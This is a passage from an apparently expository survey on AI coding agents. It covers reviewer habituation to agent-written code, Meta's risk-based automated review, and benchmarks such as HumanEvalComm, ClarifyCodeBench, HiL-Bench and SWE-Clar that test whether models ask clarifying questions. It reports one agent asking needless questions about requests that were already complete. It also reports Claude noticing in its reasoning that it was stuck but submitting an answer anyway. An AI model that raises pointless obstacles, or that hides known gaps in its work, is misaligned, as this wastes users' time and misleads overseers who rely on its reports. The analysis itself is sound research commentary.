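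There is also some evidence that reviewers read agent-written code less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

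Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly, and the agents were updated during the study. The updates may have improved the code, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The results are a reason to check what human approval involves, but they do not show that the reviewers were wrong to approve.

A project can ask a submitter for more than a signature. Before reviewing AI-written code in detail, 42% of respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Some asked the submitter to confirm that they understood the change. A submitter who can explain the last line of the warehouse function has probably read it.

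### Who judges the risk

Heander and colleagues observe that reviewers of model-written code tend to spread their effort without regard to risk. Sorting changes by risk would correct that, but a person or a tool has to do it. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. At two minutes per change, sorting that many would take more than 100 Review Responsibles working full time.

At that volume, people set the rules and software applies them to each change. Each organisation within Meta chooses its own risk threshold, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the reviewing model instead. People also decide which kinds of automated task may take part. A set of instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies only after 60 days without a production incident, among other conditions, and can permanently lose its eligibility if it causes one.

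Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The model would flag 1,000 changes, including six of those 10, and the other four would be among the 9,000 unflagged changes. An unflagged change is much safer than a flagged one, but a team that reviewed only the flagged changes would still miss 40% of the incidents. RADAR's usual thresholds are stricter, and it applies further checks. Experts at Meta also examined the incidents and appear to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded.

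People and automated systems may also disagree about which changes are safe. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automated tests. For refactoring that supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a change written by a person, and 20% one written by a model. This was the largest gap among eight kinds of change, though the survey's wording and order may have exaggerated it. Still, Monperrus and Meta both treat refactoring as a good candidate for automatic approval, while many of the respondents regard "no change in behaviour" as a claim that someone has to verify.

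RADAR lets some human-written changes merge immediately, with human review afterwards. These later reviews could show what the automated checks miss in changes they classify as safe. Adams and colleagues report reverts, incidents and waiting times, but not what the later reviewers found.

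## How HumanEvalComm tests whether a model asks before it codes

A reviewer who compares a program with its request can't find a requirement that the request leaves out, such as the rule about frozen goods in the warehouse example. A programmer who is unsure what a request means can ask before writing any code. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether language models do this. Each coding problem has a faulty description, and the model can either write the program or ask a clarifying question to try to recover missing or conflicting requirements from the person who set the task.

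HumanEvalComm tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its scores are out of date. Its design still matters because later benchmarks build on it or are meant to correct it, and because its flaws show how hard it is to grade the questions a model asks.

### How Wu and Fard made the descriptions faulty

Wu and Fard began with the 164 problems of HumanEval, whose descriptions normally contain everything a programmer needs. They rewrote each description by hand in three ways, making it ambiguous (open to more than one reasonable reading), inconsistent (contradicting itself) or incomplete (missing something the programmer needs to know).

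One of the HumanEval problems asks for a function called incr_list, which adds 1 to every number in a list. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, a follow-up study, use it to illustrate ambiguity and inconsistency. The last two rows of this table apply the same rules to the same function:

| Version | Instruction | Examples given | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 3, 4] | Nothing |
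| Ambiguous | Return list with elements incremented by a number | None | Which number to add |
| Inconsistent | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 4, 5] | Whether to add 1 or 2 |
| Incomplete | Return list with elements incremented | None | How much to add |
| Ambiguous and inconsistent | Return list with elements incremented by a number | [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 4, 5], but [5, 2] gives [6, 3] | Which number to add, and which example to believe |

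The missing examples matter because if the ambiguous version still showed that [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 3, 4], a careful reader could work out that the number is 1 and would have no reason to ask.

Wu and colleagues also define the three faults formally. Let R be the stated requirements, H the set of programs that satisfy all of them, and H* the set of programs that do what the requester wants.

- A description is ambiguous if H* is only part of H. In other words, some program fits every word of the description and is still wrong. A function that adds 5 to each number fits "incremented by a number".
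- A description is incomplete if there is a missing requirement that, once added to R, would narrow H down to H*. For incr_list, that requirement is "the amount is 1".
- A description is inconsistent if H is empty. No function can add 1 to every number and also turn [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5].

By these definitions, every incomplete description is also ambiguous. In the incr_list example, the practical difference is whether the text replaces the information with a vague phrase or omits it.

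Each of the 164 problems has an ambiguous version, an inconsistent version and an incomplete version, which makes 492 descriptions. Another 162 are both ambiguous and inconsistent, 74 are ambiguous and incomplete, and 34 are inconsistent and incomplete, for a total of 762. HumanEval's descriptions are short, so many probably have no room for two separate faults, which would explain why some pairs are rare.

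Wu and Fard rewrote the problem descriptions themselves because they found a model's rewrites inadequate. Small details can give the answer away. For example, the HumanEval function pairs_sum_to_zero checks whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero. The incomplete version calls it "candidate", presumably so that the name doesn't supply the missing condition, and its description breaks off after "two distinct elements in the list that". Wu and colleagues show that DeepSeek Coder, an open model, responded with a function that returns True if any number appears twice, which fits the incomplete description but isn't what the requester wanted.

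### From the first reply to the final program

The test has up to four steps:

1. The model receives a faulty description and a prompt that lets it either write code or ask clarifying questions.
2. If it asks, a second model, GPT-3.5, steps in as the evaluator. It sees both the original description and the faulty one, grades the questions, and answers them. It therefore also serves as a simulated user, a model or script that answers clarifying questions in place of a person.
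3. The first model receives the description again, along with its questions and the answers, and makes a second attempt, this time in code.
4. HumanEval's tests run on the final program. A model that wrote code straight away has that code tested.

Suppose a model receives the ambiguous version of incr_list and asks which number to add. The evaluator finds "by 1" in the original, grades the question as good, and answers 1. The model can now write the correct function. If the model had asked whether the list could contain text, the answer would not have helped, and the evaluator should have graded the question as bad.

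Wu and Fard measure the questions and the programs separately because a model can pass without asking anything by guessing 1, the most natural number to guess. It can also ask a good question and then fail because of an ordinary programming mistake.

### The four measures

For N descriptions, the measures are:

Communication Rate = (replies that ask questions instead of giving code) / N

Good Question Rate = (replies whose questions the evaluator grades as good) / N

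Pass@1 = (final programs that pass every test) / N

Test Pass Rate = (tests passed) / (tests run)

Suppose a model receives ten descriptions. It asks about four of them, so its Communication Rate is 40%. The evaluator grades its questions as good for three of the ten, so its Good Question Rate is 30%. Six of its ten final programs pass every test, so its Pass@1 is 60%.

Test Pass Rate gives credit for programs that are partly right. Suppose incr_list has three tests, one of which uses an empty list. A function that adds 2 instead of 1 passes the empty-list test, because there is nothing to add to, but fails the other two. It counts as a failure in Pass@1 but has a Test Pass Rate of 33%, even though it doesn't do what was asked. Pass@1 is therefore more informative for this benchmark.

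Wu and Fard also ran the models on the original HumanEval problems for comparison. Those descriptions have nothing wrong with them, so a model gets only one attempt, and it fails the problem if it asks a question instead of writing code.

### How often the models asked

Wu and Fard tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and four smaller open models. They also built an agent called Okanagan, which prompts ChatGPT to look for questions to ask.

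| Model | Pass@1, original problems | Pass@1, faulty descriptions | Communication Rate | Good Question Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.58% | 31.34% | 14.21% | 13.43% |
| CodeLlama | 29.88% | 19.35% | 10.16% | 37.55% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.83% | 47.61% | 4.82% | 41.68% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 71.78% | 45.68% | 30.76% | 61.42% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12.80% | 26.32% | 37.93% | 58.71% |
| Okanagan | 27.45% | 39.62% | 72.73% | 52.24% |

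ChatGPT asked questions in only 14.21% of cases, and its Pass@1 fell from 65.58% to 31.34%. Its Test Pass Rate fell less steeply, from 76.42% to 49.39%, perhaps because many of the wrong programs still handled some inputs correctly.

Among the five models, those that asked more questions did not reliably solve more problems. CodeQwen asked least often and had the highest Pass@1 on the faulty descriptions. DeepSeek Chat asked most often and did twice as well on the faulty descriptions as on the originals. The scoring probably explains this gap, because a question about an original problem counts as a failure, while a question about a faulty one gets the model a second attempt.

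When Wu and Fard deleted half of the text at random, only 5.5% of replies contained questions. Even when they deleted 90%, only 54.1% did. The subtlety of their other edits may therefore not fully explain why those edits prompted few questions.

Half of a HumanEval description can be enough to work from, since many descriptions state the task in a sentence and again in examples. This repetition can't explain much of the result when 90% of the description is removed, because a tenth of a sentence like "Return list with elements incremented by 1" is about four characters.

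### Which faults prompt a question

The follow-up study gives a clearer picture of how the type of fault matters. Wu and colleagues revised the benchmark as HumanEvalComm V2, in which they reworded descriptions that had been too mild to prompt a question, and they also counted questions more strictly. DeepSeek Coder's results on V2 were:

| Fault in the description | Communication Rate | Pass@1 |
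|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15.24% | 48.05% |
| Inconsistent | 1.83% | 67.12% |
| Incomplete | 51.22% | 32.33% |
| Ambiguous and inconsistent | 17.28% | 39.44% |
| Ambiguous and incomplete | 56.76% | 36.84% |
| Inconsistent and incomplete | 5.88% | 22.73% |

DeepSeek Coder asked about roughly half of the incomplete descriptions and almost none of the inconsistent ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that detecting inconsistency takes stronger reasoning. To notice the inconsistency in incr_list, a model has to work out what the example implies and compare that with the instruction, whereas a sentence that stops halfway is obviously unfinished.

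Yet among the altered descriptions, the model's Pass@1 was highest on the inconsistent ones, at 67.12%, not far below its 73.62% on the original problems. The tests still expect the original behaviour, so a model that follows the instruction and ignores the contradictory example will pass, as it would by adding 1 in incr_list. If the example had been correct and the instruction wrong, the same approach would have produced the wrong program. Pass@1 therefore does little to reward asking about a contradiction, although a person who had written contradictory requirements would probably want to know.

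Wu and colleagues conclude that two faults generally prompt more questions than one. But adding inconsistency to an incomplete description cut DeepSeek Coder's Communication Rate from 51.22% to 5.88%, and DeepSeek Chat's from 46.34% to 35.29%. The contradictory examples may have given the models some information to work from, making the gap in the description less noticeable. However, there are only about 34 descriptions of this kind, so DeepSeek Coder's 5.88% represents two questions.

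### Okanagan, an agent that drafts code before it asks

Okanagan tries to make ChatGPT ask more often by giving it up to three rounds:

1. ChatGPT writes a program from the description.
2. It reads the description and its own program together, and looks for anything unclear that it should ask about. If it finds nothing, the program stands.
3. If it asked questions, it receives the answers and writes a new program.

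The second round is a kind of self-review meant to find problems in the request rather than in the code. The draft can help because code has to be specific. A model can repeat the phrase "by a number" without noticing that it is vague, but a program has to add a particular number or take it as an input. A model that sees a 1 in its draft but not in the description has a reason to ask where it came from.

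On the faulty descriptions, Okanagan's Communication Rate was 72.73%, about five times the 14.21% for ChatGPT alone, and its Pass@1 was 39.62%, compared with 31.34%. The faulty descriptions had lowered ChatGPT's Pass@1 by about 34 points, and Okanagan recovered only about eight of them, or roughly a quarter.

On the original problems, Okanagan's Pass@1 was 27.45%, compared with 65.58% for ChatGPT, because Okanagan often asked questions about descriptions that were already complete, and each of those questions counted as a failure. If its first drafts were as good as ChatGPT's programs, it must have asked needlessly on at least 38% of the problems. If it was also equally likely to ask about easy and hard problems, the figure is about 58%, since 65.58% × (1 − 0.58) is roughly 27.5%. By that estimate, Okanagan was only slightly more likely to ask about a faulty description (73%) than a complete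 one (58%).

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many requests are faulty. Let f be the share that are. With the benchmark's scores, Okanagan does better than ChatGPT if

39.62f + 27.45(1 − f) > 31.34f + 65.58(1 − f),

which is true only when f is above about 82%. Few teams write requests that badly.

This calculation is unfair to Okanagan in one respect, because in real work a needless question doesn't end the task. The requester replies that the description is complete, or answers the question anyway, and the model then writes the code. The question causes a short delay and some annoyance, and a person who has answered several pointless questions may stop reading them carefully. A fairer benchmark would let the model continue after a needless question but lower its score for the interruption.

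### Training a model to ask

Instead of using an agent, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder on nearly 30,000 examples that pair a faulty description with a clarifying question. They called the result ClarifyCoder. The version that asked most often had a Communication Rate of 63.61% on HumanEvalComm V2, compared with 24.12% for DeepSeek Coder. Its Pass@1 on the original problems was 74.85%, compared with 73.62% for DeepSeek Coder, so the training did not damage its ability to write code from a good description.

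On the faulty descriptions, however, ClarifyCoder's Pass@1 was 29.38%, well below DeepSeek Coder's 41.95%, even though ClarifyCoder asked far more often and received answers, while DeepSeek Coder mostly wrote code without asking. Wu and colleagues say ClarifyCoder maintains its code generation capabilities, which fits its results on the original problems much better than its results on the faulty ones.

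One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. The description breaks off after "two distinct elements in the list that". ClarifyCoder detected that something was missing, but it asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements in the list. The missing information is what has to be true of the two elements, so a literal answer, "True", would not help the model write the right program. A small model may also have trouble combining a description, a question and an answer into one set of requirements, especially after training that rewarded it for asking rather than for using the reply.

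### Problems with the evaluator

The benchmark uses GPT-3.5 both to grade the questions a model asks and to answer them, and GPT-3.5 made mistakes in both tasks. Six graduate students reviewed its output and found that it graded questions too high.

In the results table, four of the five models have a Good Question Rate higher than their Communication Rate, which should be impossible because a model can't ask more good questions than questions. CodeQwen asked questions in 4.82% of its replies, yet the evaluator reported good questions in 41.68%. The evaluator must have been giving good grades to many replies that contained only code. The Good Question Rates of these four models are therefore unusable. ChatGPT's rate of 13.43% is possible but may also be too high.

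The evaluator's mistakes in answering could affect the Pass@1 scores. For four models, the evaluator revealed the missing requirement in 32% to 41% of the cases when the model had asked nothing. In the incr_list example, a model might write a function that adds 5, ask no question, and still be told that the number is 1. If the model then wrote a correct program, it would count as a success even though the model had never noticed the problem. The evaluator's prompt probably encouraged these disclosures, because GPT-3.5 was instructed in it to include anything from the original description that was missing from the rewritten one.

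A better simulated user would answer only what the tested model asked. It is hard to get this behavior from a single model that can see the full solution and is told to be helpful. It would help to use one model to decide whether the tested model's reply contains a question, and another to answer only if it does.

The Communication Rate doesn't depend on the evaluator's grades, but a reply with no question in it, such as one that only restates the problem, could count as communication. This would raise the scores of models that often fail to produce code for other reasons, so it is another reason to be careful with DeepSeek Chat's high rate.

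The measures are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. A reworded prompt moved the Good Question Rate by 22 points, more than the difference between CodeLlama and DeepSeek Chat in the table. Even with a perfect grader, rephrasing the instructions could change how models rank on this measure.

The follow-up study fixed part of this problem. Wu and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o mini, first decide whether each reply contained a question, and grade the question only if it did. With this method, DeepSeek Coder's Good Question Rate was 21.29%, down from 61.42%, and CodeQwen's was zero. Since the reworded descriptions in V2 should have prompted more questions, most of the fall probably comes from the stricter counting.

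Two of the researchers then labelled 100 replies by hand. They agreed closely with each other, and the new evaluator's rates were within 12% of theirs. But all 100 replies came from ClarifyCoder, which asks questions most of the time. The original evaluator made most of its mistakes on replies that contained no question, so a sample from CodeQwen or CodeLlama would have been a harder test of the new evaluator.

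### Problems with the descriptions

CodeQwen never asked a question on V2, but its Pass@1 was still 47.56%, almost the same as the 47.61% in the original study. On the incomplete descriptions alone, it was 46.95%. Wu and colleagues suspect data contamination, meaning that the model saw HumanEval's problems and solutions during training and could recall the right program from a damaged description. This is plausible because HumanEval has been public since 2021.

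A sensible guess would have the same effect, though. A programmer who had never seen incr_list might well add 1 if told only to increment the numbers, because that is the usual meaning in programming. The function that looks for two numbers adding up to zero is a better test of memory. The phrase "two distinct elements in the list that" doesn't suggest zero, so a model that completes it correctly is very likely remembering the original. The overall Pass@1 combines both kinds of problem, so it doesn't show how much of CodeQwen's success came from memory.

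Contamination also gives a model less reason to ask, because a model that recognises the problem already has the information it would ask for. The low Communication Rates might therefore understate how often the same models would ask about an unfamiliar request. They might also overstate it, because the prompt includes permission to ask, which people seldom give a coding assistant.

Wu and colleagues rechecked the descriptions in the original benchmark and found that some weren't faulty enough to stop a competent programmer from understanding the request. A model that writes code from one of these descriptions without asking has done the right thing, but HumanEvalComm counts it as a missed question. They reworded those descriptions for V2, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

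Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, call HumanEvalComm the closest earlier benchmark to their own, but point out that it doesn't record exactly which ambiguity each description contains. The evaluator therefore has to compare the two descriptions each time to decide whether a question is relevant. If Wu and Fard had recorded that the model needs to learn which number to add in incr_list, a grader would only have had to check whether the model asked for it. Newer benchmarks, including ClarifyCodeBench, supply this information.

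The 762 descriptions also come from 164 problems, so each problem appears between four and five times on average. Memorising one solution, or being bad at one kind of task, can therefore affect a model's results on several descriptions at once. The benchmark provides less independent evidence than 762 separate problems would, so small differences between models deserve less weight.

A model in this test can either ask questions or write code, but a careful programmer often handles a small uncertainty by writing the code and stating the assumption. Given "incremented by a number", a programmer might make the number an input with a default value of 1 and tell the requester, who can correct the assumption in a few seconds if it is wrong. HumanEvalComm counts that reply as code and gives it no credit for communication. Stating the assumption may be better than asking first when the function is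 ten lines long, but a programmer ought to ask before starting a week's work on a payment system. Because the benchmark has only short functions, it can't show whether a model is more willing to ask when a mistake would be more serious.

The simulated user is also easier to deal with than most real ones because it has a complete and correct description to consult and replies immediately. The shop's manager may not have decided what the function should do with discontinued products, and may give contradictory answers on different days. Wu and colleagues state that they assume correct answers, which lets them study the questions separately from whatever else can go wrong in a conversation.

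Finally, many of the gaps in HumanEvalComm are visible in the text. Even a reader who knows nothing about the requester can see that "a number" is vague or that a sentence is unfinished. The warehouse request contains no sign that a rule about frozen goods is missing, so a model could ask about every faulty description in the benchmark and still write the warehouse function without asking anything.

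## What later tests of clarification have found

HumanEvalComm had no record of exactly what each description was missing, and its simulated user gave answers that the model hadn't asked for. Benchmarks from 2026 largely fix both problems. Some also use bigger tasks, in which the request may give no sign that a requirement is missing, as with the rule about frozen goods in the warehouse example.

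### Deleting facts and keeping a record

Fang and colleagues built ClarifyCodeBench from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem and added nothing. For each deletion, they wrote a "key question" that would recover the information and took the answer from the deleted text. The resulting 419 tasks include 199 with one gap, 169 with two and 51 with three. Their paper opens with an example of the ambiguity they had in mind, a request to output the square of A + B, which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

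The tested model has up to six rounds, and in each it must either return a program or ask exactly one question. GPT-4o decides whether the question matches one of the key questions. If it does, the model receives the recorded answer. Otherwise it receives a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point. This prevents the simulated user from revealing facts the model hasn't asked about, but a sensible question that the students didn't anticipate gets a misleading reply.

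Fang and colleagues ran each model under four conditions:

- **Full:** the model sees the original problem.
- **Ambiguous:** it sees the shortened problem and has to write code straight away.
- **Interactive:** it sees the shortened problem and can ask questions.
- **Oracle:** it sees the shortened problem along with all the key questions and their answers.

Every model did much worse on the ambiguous version of the problem than on the full one. The models recovered some of the loss by asking questions and more in the oracle condition, where they scored slightly lower than on the full problem. They could evidently use the missing facts when they had them, so much of the remaining loss in the interactive condition comes from questions they didn't ask.

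### Scoring a dialogue

To score the questions, Fang and colleagues use two measures. The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR) rewards a model for asking the key questions early. Suppose the model asks n questions about a task with K key questions. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i matches a key question for the first time, and 0 otherwise. Then

TKQR = [sum of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to n] / [sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to min(n, K)].

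The denominator is the score for asking the key questions first. Suppose the warehouse request doesn't specify the order of the list or whether each product should appear only once. A model first asks what colour the report should be, then about the order, then about duplicates. The numerator is 0 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131. The denominator is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so TKQR is 1.131/1.631, or about 0.69.

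TKQR has a loophole. If the model had asked only about the order and then written its program, n would be 1, both lines would equal 1, and it would get a perfect score with half the information. The second measure, Optimal Round Adherence (ORA), is meant to catch models that stop too early or go on too long:

ORA = exp(−(n − R)² / 2σ²), where R = K + 1 and σ ≈ 0.425R.

R is the ideal number of rounds, one for each key question and one for writing the code. The value of σ makes the score fall to 0.5 when the model is off by half of R. In the warehouse dialogue, R is 3. The paper defines n as the number of rounds with questions, which is also 3, so the dialogue gets a perfect 1 despite the wasted question, while a model that asked only the two key questions would get 0.73. Counting the coding round in n would make more sense and would swap the two scores, so small differences in ORA don't mean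 much.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 ran with extended reasoning and the others without it:

| Model | TKQR | ORA | Questions per task | Pass@1, interactive | Pass@1, full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
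| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

The tasks have 1.65 gaps on average, and only Gemini asked more questions than that, many of them about the wrong things. GPT-5 was the best at programming but not among the best at asking questions. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the full problems (50.0%) but asked even fewer questions, and its interactive Pass@1 fell to 34.3%.

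When a task had one gap, the best model asked the right question 30% of the time. When a task had two, no model found both more than 8% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline and a sign that models can't keep up a longer clarification. But Gemini, the model that reached 8%, found single gaps 27% of the time, so it would be expected to find both about 7% of the time (27% of 27%) if it had the same chance of noticing each gap independently.

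How often models asked also depended on what information was missing. Three models asked about numerical precision every time it was missing, but no model asked in more than one case in eight how to compare items or break ties. Some of these categories probably contain only a few cases.

Some of the deletions also don't remove anything essential, a problem HumanEvalComm shared. In one example, a program has to process up to 100 instructions to add or remove cards from a stack. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card when an instruction removes one. The model then wrote a program that starts with an empty stack and crashes. But the shortened problem still says that the stack starts with 100 cards, so the model had no need to ask. In another example, the students deleted a sample answer and the model returned a palindrome that was too long, though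 the problem still asked for a shortest one. Both are ordinary programming mistakes that a careful reviewer could find by comparing the program with the shortened problem.

### A user who follows a script

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) simulated the user with a lookup table instead of a language model. The table pairs each topic an agent might raise with a fixed reply. If the agent asks about order, for example, the reply might be to sort the list in descending order. This makes the conversations repeatable, but the simulated user can't rephrase anything.

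They had GPT-4o rewrite problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench in three ways, and senior engineers checked the results. Applied to the warehouse request, the three kinds of ambiguity might look like this:

- **Missing goal:** the request describes the two lists of product numbers but doesn't say what to do with them.
- **Missing premises:** it asks for the shared products but leaves out a technical condition, such as ascending order.
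- **Ambiguous terminology:** it asks the programmer to "tidy up" the two lists.

GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the problems when given the missing information and 8.94% without it. Pass@1 was lowest, at 6.71%, for problems with vague terms. Even the weakest model tested on HumanEvalComm solved 19% of that benchmark's faulty descriptions, and GPT-4o is much better at programming, so these rewrites must remove much more information.

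When agents could ask over several turns, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing premises, Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, and CodeLlama recovered 39%. Li, Wu and Chang also measured the average turn in which an agent recovers a premise, which was 1.49 for GPT5-Coder and 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT5-Coder tends to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks one and waits for the reply before asking another. The average excludes premises that the agent never recovers, so CodeLlama appears fast at 1.60 even though it missed most of them. A combined score corrects for this by giving full credit for a premise recovered in the first turn, less for one recovered later, and none for one the agent missed.

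Another of their measures, the share of the user's main intentions that an agent's questions cover, is harder to trust. All eleven agents scored lower on it over a whole conversation than in a single reply. More turns should not reduce the number of intentions an agent has covered, so the two settings probably differ in some other way.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recovered 82% of the missing premises in ClarEval but asked only 0.29 questions per task in ClarifyCodeBench. ClarEval's instructions encourage agents to ask questions, and its gaps are probably easier to see. A low rate of asking on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can't ask, and a team may be able to raise the rate by changing the model's instructions.

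### Gaps that appear during the work

A programmer often discovers what a request leaves out only after opening the code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks designed to reproduce this problem. Half are changes to real code bases and half are database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", meaning missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One database task, for instance, is to count "quick pit stops", but it doesn't specify how short a quick stop has to be.

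The agent can ask a simulated user questions at any time. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the recorded answer or the words "irrelevant question". To check that the blockers emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore them.

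The main measure, Ask-F1, is an F1 score for questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions targeted a blocker, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, whereas an ordinary average would be 44% and would make asking many irrelevant questions look like a reasonable strategy.

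Ask-F1 can be too kind to agents that ask very little. An agent that asks one good question and then guesses the other four answers gets 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that found four blockers. Neither would be likely to finish the task, because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents can almost never pass by guessing. It is therefore best to read Ask-F1 alongside the share of tasks that agents complete. In this table, a task counts as complete if at least one of three attempts passes:

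| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: must ask | Ask-F1 | Software tasks: full information | Software tasks: must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

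These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The drops are steep partly because the tasks are all-or-nothing. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 13% of the time. Still, a program that satisfies three out of four requirements may be useless to the person who asked for it.

The models failed in different ways. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, another version of the same paper, that the GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. A team could address the second kind of failure by having a person read the reasoning or a program search it for such admissions.

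### Interviewing a client, then building the software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these benchmarks and the closest to paid work. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent reads an incomplete request, inspects the files and interviews a simulated client until it is ready to start. Two runs then continue separately from the end of that interview. In one, the agent writes the software without further contact with the client, and the software has to pass every test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, for which it gets full, half or no credit. Because the runs are separate, these questions can't give the agent hints for writing the software.

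| Model | Understanding of requirements | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% |

Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A stronger model is likely to do better at both, so this doesn't prove that better understanding causes better software. With 100 tasks, the gaps between models ranked next to each other are within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra may have had a small advantage because Li and colleagues used it to identify the requirements and to help write the tests.

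A comparison of three conditions is better evidence that clarification helps. Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models in each condition. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without a client, 49% with the usual interview, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. The interview closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash.

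Much of the rest comes from questions the agents didn't ask. By the end of the interviews, the nine models had each drawn out, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements left out of the request. They could work out some of the others from the files. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, 3% to 6% of the models' answers about it were wrong, and up to another 15% were incomplete.

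Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models keep asking questions while they wrote the software. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused old assumptions with new answers as their code and the conversation changed together. This result is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' finding that gaps emerge during the work, because agents in SWE-Clar can explore the files before the interview ends. For now, it seems best to have an agent explore first, then ask, then write the code, though the strongest models might cope better with mixing these steps.

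In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that models have trouble using what they learn. They had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects from vague descriptions, with a simulated user who could give only prewritten answers. GPT-5.5 recovered 74% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 70%, yet Claude's programs passed slightly more of the test cases (38.2% compared with 37.2%). On a smaller set of projects, the researchers attached all the recoverable answers to the description in advance. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single well-organised document. An agent that interviews someone might therefore do better if it rewrites the answers as one specification before it starts coding.

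### Training models to ask

Training can make models ask more clarifying questions, but whether their code improves depends on what the training rewards. Wu and colleagues trained ClarifyCoder to imitate example questions. It asked good questions more than twice as often as its base model, but solved fewer of the problems with faulty descriptions.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out questions and receives a score for them. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about incomplete bug reports for a separate coding agent. The score favoured questions that the report didn't already answer, that the person who wrote it could plausibly answer, and that concerned the information most useful for fixing bugs, such as error messages. On 250 reports, the results were:

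| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the more important result is that it needed 41% fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for questions that users can answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions at all. Someone reporting a bug can usually paste an error message but can't say in what order the program's internal parts ran.

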